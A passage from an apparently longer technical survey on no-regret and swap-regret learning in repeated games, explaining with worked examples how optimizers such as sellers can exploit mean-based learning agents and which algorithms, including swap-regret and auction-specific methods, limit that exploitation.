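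Here the two benchmarks are no longer equally easy to reach in the long run, as they were when the same table came up every round. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an efficient algorithm that learns to earn the minimax value against any opponent, without seeing the opponent's actions. Its total shortfall over K episodes grows like K^(2/3), so the average shortfall per episode approaches zero. The guarantee also covers games with many players and conflicting or shared interests, and the bound doesn't depend on how many actions the opponents have.

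They also prove that matching the best policy in hindsight can take a number of episodes exponential in the episode length H. Their hard case resembles a combination lock. At each step the agent makes one of two choices, and only one sequence of choices leads to the high payoff. The opponent scrambles the states along the way, so the agent learns nothing until the end of the episode. With 30 steps there are more than a billion sequences to try, while the best policy in hindsight plays the right one from the start. The floor in such a game is low, because an opponent with that much control could withhold the payoff.

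In *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, Liu, Wang and Jin (2022) prove another exponential lower bound that applies even when the agent sees the opponent's actions. The bound holds even if the opponent keeps to one fixed strategy that depends on the history of the episode, because such an opponent can reproduce any decision problem with a hidden state, and some of those take exponentially long to learn. If the opponent reveals its whole policy after every episode, regret against policies that use only the current state can grow as slowly as √K. But the computation remains intractable in general, even when the agent knows the rules of the game.

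More recent work has improved the guarantee for the minimax value. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, use a benchmark between the two: what the agent could have secured if the opponent had been limited to the policies it actually used. Against an opponent who never changes policy, this is the same as external regret, and their algorithm's shortfall then grows like √K. Against an opponent who changes constantly, it grows like K^(2/3), as before. In November the same four researchers reached √K against every opponent, in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (2026). Over a million episodes, that reduces the shortfall from the order of 10,000 to the order of 1,000. The new algorithm is impractical, however, because it keeps a separate weight for each of up to (HK + 1)^S tables of predictions, where S is the number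 of states. Ten steps, five states and 10,000 episodes already allow about 10²⁵ tables. (The paper's introduction describes low external regret as well established when the opponent's actions are visible, which is hard to reconcile with the 2022 lower bound.)

Efficient algorithms cannot always guarantee low regret, even when all players run the same one. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, prove under standard assumptions that no efficient algorithm can give every player vanishing regret in all three-player Markov games, even if its designer knows the game and controls all the players. A coarse correlated equilibrium can be found efficiently, but the players need a shared source of random numbers to play it, and independent agents working for different users would have to agree on that source.

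## How can an opponent take advantage of a no-regret agent, and what stops it?

Regret is calculated with the opponent's moves held fixed, but an optimizer is an opponent that plans its moves. If it knows how the agent learns, it can choose a sequence of moves that leaves the agent with almost no regret and still gives the optimizer a far higher payoff than any fixed strategy would.

### The Stackelberg value

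The benchmark for the optimizer's payoff is its Stackelberg value, which is the most it can expect to earn in a one-shot game where it moves first. In this game, the optimizer announces a mixed strategy and keeps to it, and the other player gives a best response, breaking ties in the optimizer's favour.

The coffee game's limit of $40 a day is the seller's Stackelberg value. Suppose the seller announces that it will charge $60 with probability p and $90 otherwise. The café expects 10 + 30p from ordering and 20 from the catalogue, so it orders if p is at least 1/3. The seller expects a profit of 50 − 30p on each order, so its best choice is p = 1/3, which earns it $40. For larger games, a computer can solve a linear program for each of the learner's actions to find the announcement that gives the optimizer the highest payoff while keeping that action a best response.

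Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that an optimizer can get as close as it likes to this value against any no-regret learner. They assume that none of the learner's actions can be replaced by a mixture of the others that always does at least as well. The optimizer adjusts its strategy slightly so that the response it wants is strictly the best. If the seller charges $60 on 35% of days, for example, ordering beats the catalogue by an average of 50 cents. Each day the agent uses the catalogue then adds 50 cents to its expected regret, so a no-regret agent uses it on a share of days that shrinks toward zero, and the seller's profit approaches $39.50.

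An optimizer can therefore count on roughly its Stackelberg value, and an algorithm is manipulable if some game lets the optimizer earn more.

### Steering a mean-based agent

Most of the standard no-regret algorithms can be manipulated because they are mean-based, meaning they rarely play an action whose total past payoff is well behind the best. Formally, an algorithm is γ-mean-based if, over T rounds, it plays an action with probability at most γ whenever that action's total is more than γT behind another's. γ must shrink to zero as T grows. Exponential weights, Follow the Leader with random head starts, and Exp3 are all mean-based. With three actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and 10,000 rounds, exponential weights is less than 1% as likely to play an action 500 points behind the leader as it is to play the leader.

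Hartline works through a game from Deng and colleagues in which this habit hurts the user. The optimizer chooses the row and the agent chooses the column, but each cell still lists the user's payoff first. One payoff in the original game is an arbitrarily small positive number, set here to 0.1.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0.1, 0 | −1, −2 | 0, −2 |
| **Down** | −1, 0 | 1, −2 | 0, 2 |

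The optimizer wants to play Down while the agent plays Right. But an agent that expects Down will play Middle, which costs the optimizer 2. If the optimizer commits to playing Up with probability p, the possibilities are:

| Probability of Up | Agent's best response | Optimizer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Middle | −2 |
| 0.5 to 0.91 | Right | 2 − 4p, so at most 0 |
| Above 0.91 | Left | 0 |

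The Stackelberg value is therefore 0. Now suppose the optimizer plays Up for the first 5,000 of 10,000 rounds and Down for the rest. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the agent always play the action with the highest total so far.

| Rounds | Optimizer plays | Agent plays | Totals for Left, Middle, Right at the end | Optimizer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5,000 | Up | Left | 500, −5,000, 0 | 0 |
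| 5,001–5,500 | Down | Left | 0, −4,500, 0 | 0 |
| 5,501–10,000 | Down | Right | −4,500, 0, 0 | 9,000 |

During the first half, Middle builds up a deficit of 5,000 points. Middle is the best response to Down, but erasing that deficit takes the whole second half, and the agent plays Right in the meantime. The optimizer averages 0.9 a round, and this approaches 1 if the payoff of 0.1 shrinks towards zero. An agent running exponential weights switches more gradually, which lowers the optimizer's average. By my calculation from the algorithm's probabilities, the optimizer would average about 0.6 over 10,000 rounds and 0.87 over a million.

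The user gains 500 points from Left, then loses them and ends with 0. No fixed action would have earned more than 0, so the agent has no regret. The user's security level is also 0, because always playing Right guarantees 0 and no mixture guarantees more. Both promises from the previous section hold, even though the agent played Right for 4,500 rounds while the opponent always played Down, and Middle would have earned a point in each of those rounds.

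For a general game, Deng and colleagues describe the optimizer's task as moving a point through space. The point's coordinates are the agent's running totals, and the largest coordinate determines the agent's next action. Each move earns the optimizer an immediate payoff and also shifts the point, perhaps towards a region where the agent's response is more profitable for the optimizer.

An upper limit on the gain is easier to find. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) shows that a linear program gives the most an optimizer can earn against any no-regret learner. The program searches over all long-run patterns of joint play in which the learner has no regret. In the three-action game the limit is about 1.05 a round, so the simple plan of Up followed by Down gets most of it. The paper also proves that for every game there is some no-regret algorithm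 against which the optimizer can reach the limit.

### A seller that takes the whole surplus

The user loses almost nothing in the three-action game because the optimizer's gain doesn't come out of the user's payoff, but in a sale it does. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller who offers one item each round to a buyer whose value for it varies from round to round.

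Their example can be adapted to the café. Suppose a crate is worth $25 to the owner on half of days, $50 on a quarter and $100 on a quarter, and costs the seller nothing to supply. The agent knows each day's value, while the seller knows only the probabilities. The seller earns an average of $25 a day whether the price is fixed at $25, $50 or $100.

The seller can do better by letting the agent choose each day between a high bid, which wins the crate, and no bid. Over 1,200 days, the high bid costs nothing for the first 600 and $100 after that. A mean-based agent keeps a separate record for each value:

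- On $100 days, bidding never loses money, so the agent always bids.
- On $50 days, bidding gains $50 during the free period and loses $50 afterwards. The total reaches zero only at the very end, so again the agent always bids.
- On $25 days, bidding gains $25 and then loses $75. The total runs out after day 800, and the agent stops.

The seller earns $100 a day for 200 days and then $100 on about half of the remaining 400 days, an average of $33.33 a day over the whole period. The user keeps an average of $12.50 a day, all of it from free crates on days when the crate is worth $100. On days when the crate is worth less, the later overpayments exactly cancel the earlier gains.

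By adding more bid levels and timing the free period for each, the seller can push its revenue as close as it likes to the crate's full average value of $50 a day. Braverman and colleagues prove that one such scheme works against every mean-based buyer and every distribution of values. The user is left with practically nothing, yet the agent has no regret, because never bidding would also have earned nothing. If the cheapest crates were worth $26 instead of $25, the best fixed price would be $26, and a seller who posted it would leave the user $24.50 a day. Being steered would cost the user nearly all of that. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends full extraction to auctions with several mean-based buyers.

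Continuing to pay $100 for a $50 crate can be reasonable. The agent can't tell from its records whether the high price is permanent, and an agent that abandoned a good action after every bad spell would do badly against other sellers.

If the agent never bids more than the item is worth, the seller can no longer take everything, but it can still earn more than a fixed price would bring by setting a high minimum bid and lowering it over time. In the example with $25 crates, Braverman and colleagues find a scheme of this kind that earns the seller $29.17 a day and leaves the user $16.67. They also construct a no-regret algorithm that prevents the seller from earning more in the long run than the best fixed price would bring. For each value of the crate, the algorithm checks whether the agent would have done better by bidding as it did on days when the crate was worth less.

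Braverman and colleagues cite evidence that most advertisers on the search engine Bing bid in a way consistent with no-regret learning. They also point out that a start-up bidding on its own name may have no rival bidders, in which case its only opponent is the search engine, which can adjust the minimum price in response to past bids.

### Where low regret is enough

Deng and colleagues identify two kinds of game in which no optimizer can beat its Stackelberg value by more than a vanishing amount per round, whatever no-regret algorithm the learner uses.

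In a constant-sum game, the two players' payoffs always add up to the same number, so whatever the learner earns comes out of the optimizer's share. The learner earns at least as much as a best response to the frequencies with which the optimizer played its actions, minus the learner's regret. The optimizer therefore gets at most what it would have earned by announcing those frequencies in advance, plus the learner's regret.

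Low regret also suffices when the learner has only two actions, such as the café's choice between the seller and the catalogue. Suppose the seller charges $60 for 100 days, which gives ordering from the seller a $2,000 lead over the catalogue. The seller can then charge $90 for 200 days before a mean-based agent stops ordering. Its profit over the 300 days is 100 × $20 + 200 × $50 = $12,000, the same $40 a day it could have earned with a fixed mixture of prices. The user averages $20 a day.

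The buyer in the previous example also had only two bids to choose from, but its value changed from day to day. A plan for that buyer specifies a bid for each of three values, so there are eight possible plans, and the two-action result doesn't apply.

### What the optimizer has to know

In the three-action game, the optimizer has to know the agent's payoffs, but it doesn't need to know its exact algorithm, because the same plan works against every mean-based agent if the game is long enough. A user might hope to be safer if the agent keeps its payoffs secret.

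Secrecy can slow an optimizer down. Even to find its Stackelberg strategy, it has to test how the agent responds to different mixtures of moves. A mean-based agent responds to its whole history, so after 1,000 rounds of one mixture, the optimizer may need a comparable number of rounds of another before the response changes. Mean-based agents can therefore be harder to learn about than agents with no swap regret, even though they are easier to exploit. Brown and colleagues construct games where the number of rounds needed to find the strategy grows exponentially with the number of actions against a mean-based agent, but only polynomially against any agent with no swap regret.

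The agent can also mislead the optimizer. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) proves that a learner can still have no regret while acting as if it had different payoffs and punishing the optimizer whenever the optimizer tries its Stackelberg strategy. This can work even if the optimizer receives correct information about the learner.

Planning against a no-regret learner can be hard even for an optimizer that knows both players' payoffs and the exact learning rule. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a plan whose payoff per round is within some fixed amount of the best plan's. The result covers a broad class of mean-based learners, and it holds even if the optimizer may use mixed strategies and only has to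 match the best plan that uses pure ones.

This offers the user little protection. The proof covers specially constructed games with many actions, and it rules out only finding a nearly optimal plan in every one of them. A seller can profit from a plan that is far from optimal, and giving crates away before raising the price takes no difficult computation.

### Swap regret

The agent was vulnerable in the three-action game because it judged all its actions on one common record. Middle looked bad because of rounds in which the agent had been playing Left. Swap regret avoids this by separately comparing each action the agent used with the alternatives, over only the rounds in which the agent used it. *From External to Internal Regret* (Blum and Mansour, 2007) gives an investor's example: "every time you bought IBM, you should have bought Microsoft instead".

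With the notation of the previous section, the swap regret per round is

(1/n) × max over f of Σᵢ [uᵢ(f(aᵢ)) − uᵢ(aᵢ)],

where f is a rule that assigns a substitute to every action. An action may be its own substitute. With three actions there are 27 such rules. External regret considers only the three that replace everything with the same action, so swap regret is never smaller than external regret, and a no-swap-regret agent keeps every promise that a no-regret agent makes.

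In the 10,000 rounds above, the agent played Left for 5,500 rounds and earned 0. Replacing Left would not have helped, because in those rounds Middle would have lost 4,500 points and Right would also have earned 0. But replacing Right with Middle would have gained 4,500 points, so the swap regret is 0.45 a round even though the external regret is zero. The swap regret approaches 0.5 as the payoff of 0.1 shrinks.

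The two-action result follows from the same definition. With actions A and B, the only rule that external regret doesn't cover is the one that exchanges them. The gain from exchanging them is the gain from replacing A with B plus the gain from replacing B with A. Each is the regret towards one fixed action, so if both are small, swap regret is small too.

In the long run, players with no swap regret reach a correlated equilibrium, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. The definition uses an imaginary mediator who draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and tells each player only that player's own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by replacing a recommended action with another while the others follow their recommendations.

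The record of the three-action game is a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated equilibrium. The optimizer and the agent play Up and Left in 50% of rounds, Down and Left in 5%, and Down and Right in 45%. This is a coarse correlated equilibrium because neither player has external regret. The optimizer has none because always playing Down against the same moves would also have earned it 0.9. It isn't a correlated equilibrium because an agent told to play Right would know that the optimizer is about to play Down, and would switch to Middle.

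### Turning a no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret one

Blum and Mansour show how to build a no-swap-regret agent out of ordinary no-regret algorithms. If there are k actions, the agent runs k copies of the algorithm, and each copy is responsible for one action. Every round goes as follows:

1. Each copy recommends a probability for every action.
2. The agent finds probabilities p for its actions that reproduce themselves: if it picks a copy according to p and then an action according to that copy's advice, each action comes up with the same probability as in p.
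3. The agent draws its action from p.
4. After the round, it reports the payoffs of all the actions to every copy, but multiplies them by the probability of the action for which that copy is responsible.

Suppose there are two actions, A and B. The copy for A recommends A with probability 0.8, and the copy for B recommends A with probability 0.4. The agent then plays A with probability 2/3, because 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 2/3. This is called a stationary distribution, and one always exists. Each copy is given the payoffs multiplied by the probability that the agent plays its action. If A earns 0 and B earns 1, the copy for A gets payoffs of 0 and 2/3, and the copy for B gets 0 and 1/3. Under their own recommendations, the copies' expected payoffs are 0.2 × 2/3 and 0.6 × 1/3. These add up to 1/3, which is also the agent's expected payoff.

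That equality is the core of the proof. Let R be the largest total regret of any copy. The copy for action a earns at least as much as any fixed substitute f(a) would have earned on the payoffs reported to that copy, minus R. Adding this up over all k copies shows that the agent's expected payoff is at least what it would have earned by replacing every action a with f(a), minus kR. This holds for any choice of substitutes, so the total swap regret is at most kR.

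In the three-action game, the copy responsible for Right gets most of its data from rounds in which the agent is likely to play Right. Once the optimizer has switched to Down and the agent has moved to Right, Middle earns a point more than Right each round. The copy for Right soon recommends Middle, because Middle's earlier deficit is recorded mainly in the copy for Left.

With exponential weights, this argument bounds swap regret by 2kh√(ln k / n) per round, where h is again the range of payoffs. Since the copies share each round's payoffs between them, a more careful analysis reduces the bound to

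2h√(k ln k / n).

This bound has an extra factor of k under the root compared with the bound for external regret, so reaching the same level takes k times as many rounds. For ten actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound after 10,000 rounds is 0.10, compared with 0.03 for external regret. Reducing it to 0.03 takes 100,000 rounds. Blum and Mansour also adapt the method to agents that see only their own payoffs, which need even more rounds.

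*Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2023) and *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2023) independently reduced the dependence on k, which had looked like a serious obstacle for agents with very many actions. For a fixed swap regret target, their algorithms need a number of rounds that grows only as a power of the logarithm of k. Both papers measure swap regret on the agent's probabilities, because an agent judged on the actions it actually draws needs a number of rounds at least roughly proportional to k.

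TreeSwap, an algorithm from Dagan and colleagues, runs several copies of a no-regret algorithm at different speeds and plays the average of their outputs. The fastest copy updates every round and restarts after M rounds, the next updates once every M rounds, and so on. If M rounds are enough to bring external regret down to ε, then TreeSwap with d copies has swap regret of at most ε + 1/d after Mᵈ rounds.

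Because of the power of d, low targets take a very large number of rounds. Even a target of half the payoff range, which is a weak promise, takes many. With a million actions, the bounds above give about 8 billion rounds for TreeSwap and about 220 million for the older method. TreeSwap needs fewer rounds than the older method when the number of actions is astronomical, as it is when an action is a complete plan for a long negotiation. A plan with 100 yes-or-no decisions has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, so TreeSwap would need about a trillion rounds and the older method more than 10³³. Both teams also prove lower bounds showing that the number of rounds has to grow either almost in proportion to k or exponentially in some power of 1/ε.

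### Why the optimizer can't beat a no-swap-regret agent

Deng and colleagues prove that an optimizer facing a no-swap-regret learner earns at most its Stackelberg value V per round, plus an amount that shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. Hartline's version of the proof also shows how fast that amount shrinks.

For each agent action b, the frequencies of the optimizer's moves in the rounds where the agent played b form a mixed strategy. If b is a best response to that strategy, the optimizer could have announced the strategy in advance and received b in reply. The optimizer's average payoff in those rounds is therefore at most V, by the definition of the Stackelberg value.

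Suppose b isn't quite a best response, and the best substitute would have earned the user ρ more per round. The optimizer's average payoff in the rounds where the agent plays b can then exceed V, but by at most Cρ, where C is a constant that depends on the game. This bound holds because a linear program gives the most the optimizer can earn when the agent tolerates a shortfall of ρ, and that maximum rises with ρ along a finite number of straight segments. The average shortfall over all the agent's actions, weighted by how often it played each one, is the swap regret r, so the optimizer's overall average payoff is at most V + Cr.

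The argument would fail with external regret, because low external regret doesn't guarantee low regret within each group of rounds. In the three-action game, the optimizer always played Down in the rounds where the agent played Right, and Right is not a best response to Down.

In that game C is 2, and the run above meets the bound exactly, with a swap regret of 0.45 and a gain of 0.9. If the agent uses Blum and Mansour's method instead, its swap regret after 10,000 rounds is at most 0.073 a round, so no plan can earn the optimizer more than about 0.15, compared with about 0.6 against exponential weights. Over a million rounds, that limit falls to 0.015, while the optimizer's payoff against exponential weights rises to 0.87.

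The proof covers one optimizer and one learner with no private information. Cases with private information or several learners need separate treatment.

### Is swap regret the right condition?

Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) prove in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* that no condition weaker than no swap regret is enough to cap the optimizer's payoff at its Stackelberg value. If a learning algorithm has a total swap regret of R on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which an optimizer earns R/2 more in total than its Stackelberg value would give it.

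They build the game from the bad sequence itself. The optimizer gets one action for each round of the sequence, and playing that action gives the agent's actions the payoffs they had in that round. By playing its actions in order, the optimizer reproduces the whole sequence, and the algorithm makes the same mistakes as before. The optimizer's own payoff is half of what the agent would have gained by using the best substitute, which adds up to R/2. Yet the optimizer can't expect a positive payoff by announcing a strategy, because an agent that gives a best response has nothing to gain from a substitute. (A refinement of the construction makes the number of optimizer actions depend only on the number of the agent's actions.)

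The three-action game has nearly the same design. When the agent plays Right, the optimizer's payoff is always twice what the user would gain from Middle, so the optimizer profits from the agent's mistake.

An opponent can therefore exploit an algorithm with large swap regret in some game, but not necessarily in the one its user is playing. A café with two options, or a player in a constant-sum game, can safely use exponential weights. The extra protection of low swap regret matters for an agent that must work in many games, or in one whose payoffs the designer doesn't know.

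The optimizer can sometimes profit from large swap regret with a fixed plan. Against the café agent that never looks at its records, the seller always charges $90 and makes $50 a day, $10 more than its Stackelberg value.

### A slow cap, and what it leaves the user

The constant C can be large, and the cap then takes hold slowly. Hartline gives an example in which the agent loses very little by making a mistake that is worth a lot to the optimizer. With the user's payoff first and the small payoff set to 0.01, the game is:

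| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 1 | 0.01, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The optimizer wants the agent to play Left against Up. But if the optimizer announces any chance of playing Up, the agent's best response is Right, so the Stackelberg value is 0. An agent that always played Left against Up would have a swap regret of only 0.01 a round, and the optimizer would earn 1, so the constant C is 100.

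With two actions, low external regret is enough to stop the optimizer from taking advantage of the agent. But if the agent runs exponential weights, tuned for payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound on its regret falls to 0.01 only after about 28,000 rounds. Until then, the guarantee doesn't rule out the agent playing Left every round. The user would lose little, at most 0.01 points per round, but the optimizer could gain a lot.

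This is also why the cap on the opponent's gain does not raise the minimum payoff the user is guaranteed. In the three-action game, low swap regret cuts the optimizer's long-run payoff from 0.9 to 0. If the optimizer then plays a fixed strategy that earns it 0, the user gets between 0 and 0.1, compared with 0 under manipulation. In the coffee game, a seller that earns almost its full $40 a day from a no-swap-regret café leaves the user with barely more than the $20 the catalogue would have secured anyway.

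## Does low swap regret still protect with private information or several learners?

The proof that low swap regret caps an optimizer's payoff covers one learner with no private information. A buying agent usually has private information about what the item is worth to its user that day, and it often shares a market with other users' agents.

### One record for each private value

Game theorists call a player's private information its type, and a game with types a Bayesian game. Both sides know how likely each type is, but only the learner sees its actual type. The Stackelberg value is then the most an optimizer can earn from a fixed strategy when the learner best-responds for every type.

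An obvious defence is to run a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each type. Mansour and colleagues show that this fails, with an example that fits the café. Suppose a crate is worth $25 to the owner on half of days and $50 on the other half. The seller charges either nothing or $100, and the agent decides whether to order before it sees the price. With a fixed mixture of prices, the seller can earn at most $25 a day, for example by charging $100 on a quarter of days. Suppose it instead gives crates away for the first half of the period and charges $100 for the rest. As in the earlier example with these prices, the agent orders to the end on $50 days and stops two thirds of the way through on $25 days. The seller averages $33.33 a day and the user ends with nothing. (The paper gives the seller slightly more, because of a slip about when the agent stops.)

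Neither record contains any swap regret, because with two actions, low external regret is enough to keep swap regret low. The mistake shows up only when the two records are compared. If the agent had treated $50 days as it treated $25 days, and stopped after two thirds of the period, the user would have gained an average of $16.67 on each $50 day.

Separate records still limit the damage. Mansour and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the optimizer earns no more than it could if it also saw the type each day, which here is $37.50. They also give an algorithm that lets the agent copy its own behaviour from other types. It handles the café example and puts a tighter cap on the optimizer's earnings, but the agent must solve a system of quadratic equations every round, and they had no method guaranteed to solve it quickly.

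### Swapping whole plans

A more thorough defence treats each complete plan, which assigns an action to every type, as a single action. An agent with no swap regret over plans is safe. However, ten actions and ten types make ten billion plans, and the number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of plans. Games that unfold in steps, such as negotiations, have the same problem.

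Plans also make swap regret ambiguous. Suppose the agent orders with probability one half on each kind of day. It might be mixing "always order" with "never order", or "order only on $25 days" with "order only on $50 days". Replacing "always order" with another plan changes the first mixture but not the second. Researchers have therefore proposed several definitions of swap regret, which all agree in ordinary games. The table lists four of them, from weakest to strongest.

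| Kind of swap regret | Substitutes it considers | Does keeping it low cap the optimizer? | Cost of keeping it low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear changes to the agent's mixed plan | Not always, but the cap requires it | Efficient |
| Profile | Best responses within each part of the average record | Yes, and the cap requires it | Efficient |
| Polytope | Any plan for any other, with mixtures read in the agent's favour | Yes | Known method is exponential in the number of types |
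| Normal-form | Any plan for any other, with the agent drawing whole plans | Yes | Conjectured to be intractable |

Mansour and colleagues introduced polytope swap regret and proved that keeping it low is sufficient to prevent an optimizer from earning more than its Stackelberg value. They also proved that low linear swap regret is necessary, but found by computer search that it is not sufficient. In a game with two types and two actions, an optimizer facing a learner with low linear swap regret earned 0.7575 a round, above its Stackelberg value of 0.74.

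Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, found a condition between the two that is both necessary and sufficient. It covers Bayesian games and sequential games such as poker and bargaining, as long as there are only two players. They define profile swap regret as follows:

1. Take the average record of joint play over all rounds.
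2. Split it into weighted parts, in each of which the agent uses one mixed plan and the opponent, independently, uses one mixed strategy.
3. For each part, work out how much more a best response to the opponent's strategy would have earned, and average these amounts using the weights.
4. Choose the split that makes this average as low as possible.

If the result is zero, the agent gives a best response in every part. The optimizer then earns at most its Stackelberg value in each part, and therefore overall. If the result stays above zero, the record lies outside the convex set of all mixtures of best-response parts, so a plane separates the two. The plane's coefficients describe the payoffs of an optimizer who would earn more from this record than from any fixed strategy, so the agent is manipulable.

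Calculating profile swap regret from a record of play is NP-hard, even in Bayesian games, but an agent can still keep it low efficiently. The average record is fairly small. With ten actions, ten types and ten possible prices, it has 1,000 entries, whereas a mixture of plans would need ten billion. The agent uses approachability to steer this record towards the set of records with no regret, and a recent optimization technique lets it do so without testing exactly whether the record is in that set. Its total profile swap regret grows like √T over T rounds. The optimizer's total gain above its Stackelberg value is at most of the order of √(dT), where d is the dimension of the game. According to Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, these are the first efficient algorithms with such a guarantee.

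The agent has to see what the opponent does. If it sees only what each of its own plans would have earned, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that it needs low polytope swap regret instead, and Mansour and colleagues suspect that achieving this always takes exponential resources. An opponent can therefore make protection much harder by hiding its moves. But with only one opponent, the user's protection does not depend on anyone else's software.

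### Bidding in repeated auctions

Auctions have enough structure for a much simpler defence. Zhao (2026), in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, converts any no-regret algorithm into one that limits what a seller can gain by changing the auction over time. Each round of the method has three steps:

1. The no-regret algorithm assigns a share to every possible bid, with the shares adding up to 1.
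2. The agent turns the shares into a rule that never bids less for a more valuable item. Suppose the item's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and the bids $0, $50 and $100 have shares of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The agent then bids nothing for values up to $60, and $50 for anything higher.
3. After the auction, the agent works out how fast the user's expected payoff would change if each bid's share rose slightly. It reports these rates to the algorithm as if they were the payoffs of the bids.

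If a bid of $50 would have won and cost $50, the algorithm credits that bid with $10 more than a bid of $0. That is the user's gain on an item worth $60, the boundary value at which the agent switches between the two bids. Gains on more valuable items don't add to the credit, which stops a seller from building up the agent's trust with free items.

Suppose one bidder has these values and can bid only $0 or $100. The $100 bid always wins, but it costs nothing for the first 5,000 rounds and $100 for the next 5,000. An agent that keeps a separate record for each value, and always plays the action that has done better so far, pays the seller an average of about $35 a round. Under Zhao's method, the boundary falls towards $0 during the free period, so the credit for bidding $100 almost stops growing and the agent soon stops bidding $100 once the price rises. With exponential weights tuned for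 payoffs between −$100 and $100, the seller averages about $14 a round, less than the $25 it could have earned by charging $50 throughout. The user keeps about $21 a round, compared with $12.50 when the agent keeps separate records.

The seller's benchmark is the expected revenue of Roger Myerson's optimal auction, which is the highest possible in any auction where bidders do best to bid their true values and never expect to lose by doing so. With one bidder, it is the revenue from the best fixed price. If all n bidders use Zhao's method with exponential weights, the seller's total revenue over T rounds exceeds T times this benchmark by at most the order of n√(T log K), where K is the number of steps between the lowest and highest bid. The bound for the earlier algorithm by Braverman and colleagues grows like T^(3/4), although that algorithm can learn from less information. Over a million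 rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(3/4) is about 32,000.

The proof compares each auction with an imaginary one that picks the same winners but sets payments so that honest bidding is optimal. The imaginary auction can't earn more than Myerson's. The real auction's extra revenue over the imaginary one equals what the bidders' algorithms would have gained, on the payoffs reported to them, by putting the whole share on a bid of zero. Over all rounds, that gain is at most the algorithms' total regret.

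The agent must know the distribution of its user's values, and those values must be independent of the other bidders' values. After each round, it must be able to work out what every possible bid would have won and cost. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, knowing the highest competing bid is enough. The seller may change the format every round, but a higher bid must never reduce the chance of winning, and a bid of zero must cost nothing, which rules out an entry fee.

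Each bidder's regret is at most on the order of √(T log K) whatever its rivals do, and no algorithm can improve on that order in the worst case. The theorem caps the seller's revenue only when every bidder uses the method. A user whose agent is the only bidder therefore gets both guarantees, but when there are other bidders, the guaranteed revenue cap also depends on which algorithms they use.

### Several learners facing one optimizer

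Against a single no-regret learner, an optimizer can count on roughly its Stackelberg value. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) shows that this can fail against two. In its example, one learner chooses Top or Bottom and the other chooses Left or Right. Each learner gets 1 at Top-Left or Bottom-Right and 0 otherwise. The optimizer has only one action, and earns 1 at Bottom-Right and 0 at Top-Left. If the learners start at Top-Left, they can stay there forever without regret, and the optimizer gets 0 instead of its Stackelberg value of 1.

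The optimizer can do worse than it would in any Nash equilibrium between the learners. D'Andrea changes the optimizer's payoffs so that every such equilibrium gives it 0, then constructs learners that cycle through Top-Left, Bottom-Right and Bottom-Left, which gives the optimizer an average of −1/3. Neither learner has swap regret, because the cycle is a correlated equilibrium, but their users get only 2/3 a round, when settling on either good outcome would have given them 1. The optimizer can still guarantee itself the value of its best fixed strategy when the learners respond with the correlated equilibrium that is worst for the optimizer.

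A fixed strategy no longer determines how the learners will respond, so Collina and colleagues use a different benchmark for manipulation. A group of learners is jointly non-manipulable if, in the long run, the optimizer can't do better by changing its play over time than by using its best fixed mixture against the same learners.

Low swap regret for each learner does not guarantee this. In one counterexample, the optimizer picks 0 or 1, two learners each score a point for matching it, and the optimizer scores a point when the learners disagree. Both learners use Blum and Mansour's no-swap-regret method. They see the same history, so they always have the same probabilities, but they draw their actions independently. They disagree most often when each picks 0 or 1 with equal probability, which makes them disagree half the time. The optimizer can keep them close to equal probabilities by alternating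 between 0 and 1, which keeps the history balanced. If it instead picks at random with equal probability, one number will usually appear more often in the history by chance. Both learners then favor the same number and agree more often.

The loss from using a fixed mixture is small. The proof establishes a gap of only about 0.00001 a round, and tossing a fair coin actually loses about 0.014. The loss persists in longer games because learners tuned for them also respond more slowly. The users don't suffer here, since each scores about half a point a round either way.

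If the learners shared secret random numbers, they could act as a single player, and the protection in the two-player theorem would apply to them. But competing sellers may not trust each other enough to do this, and regulators often restrict what competitors may share.

### Computing an equilibrium every round

Collina and colleagues show that learners can manage without a shared secret. (ChatGPT 5.6 produced the first version of their algorithm, including its key ideas.) The learners aim for a record made up of outcomes in which they play a Nash equilibrium among themselves, given some fixed strategy of the optimizer. No learner has swap regret in such a record. In every round:

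1. Each learner adds up the differences so far between actual play and the target outcomes of earlier rounds.
2. It sets up an imaginary game in which the learners have their real payoffs, but the optimizer is paid for increasing that accumulated difference.
3. It computes a Nash equilibrium of the imaginary game and plays its own part. The whole equilibrium becomes the target outcome for the round.

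The imaginary optimizer is already doing as much as it can to increase the difference, so the real one can't increase it further. As a result, the distance between the average record and the set of target records is at most √(2/T), or 0.014 after 10,000 rounds. The learners don't need to exchange messages because they all compute the same equilibrium from the optimizer's past moves, using tie-breaking rules agreed in advance. They need to know one another's payoffs, but not the optimizer's.

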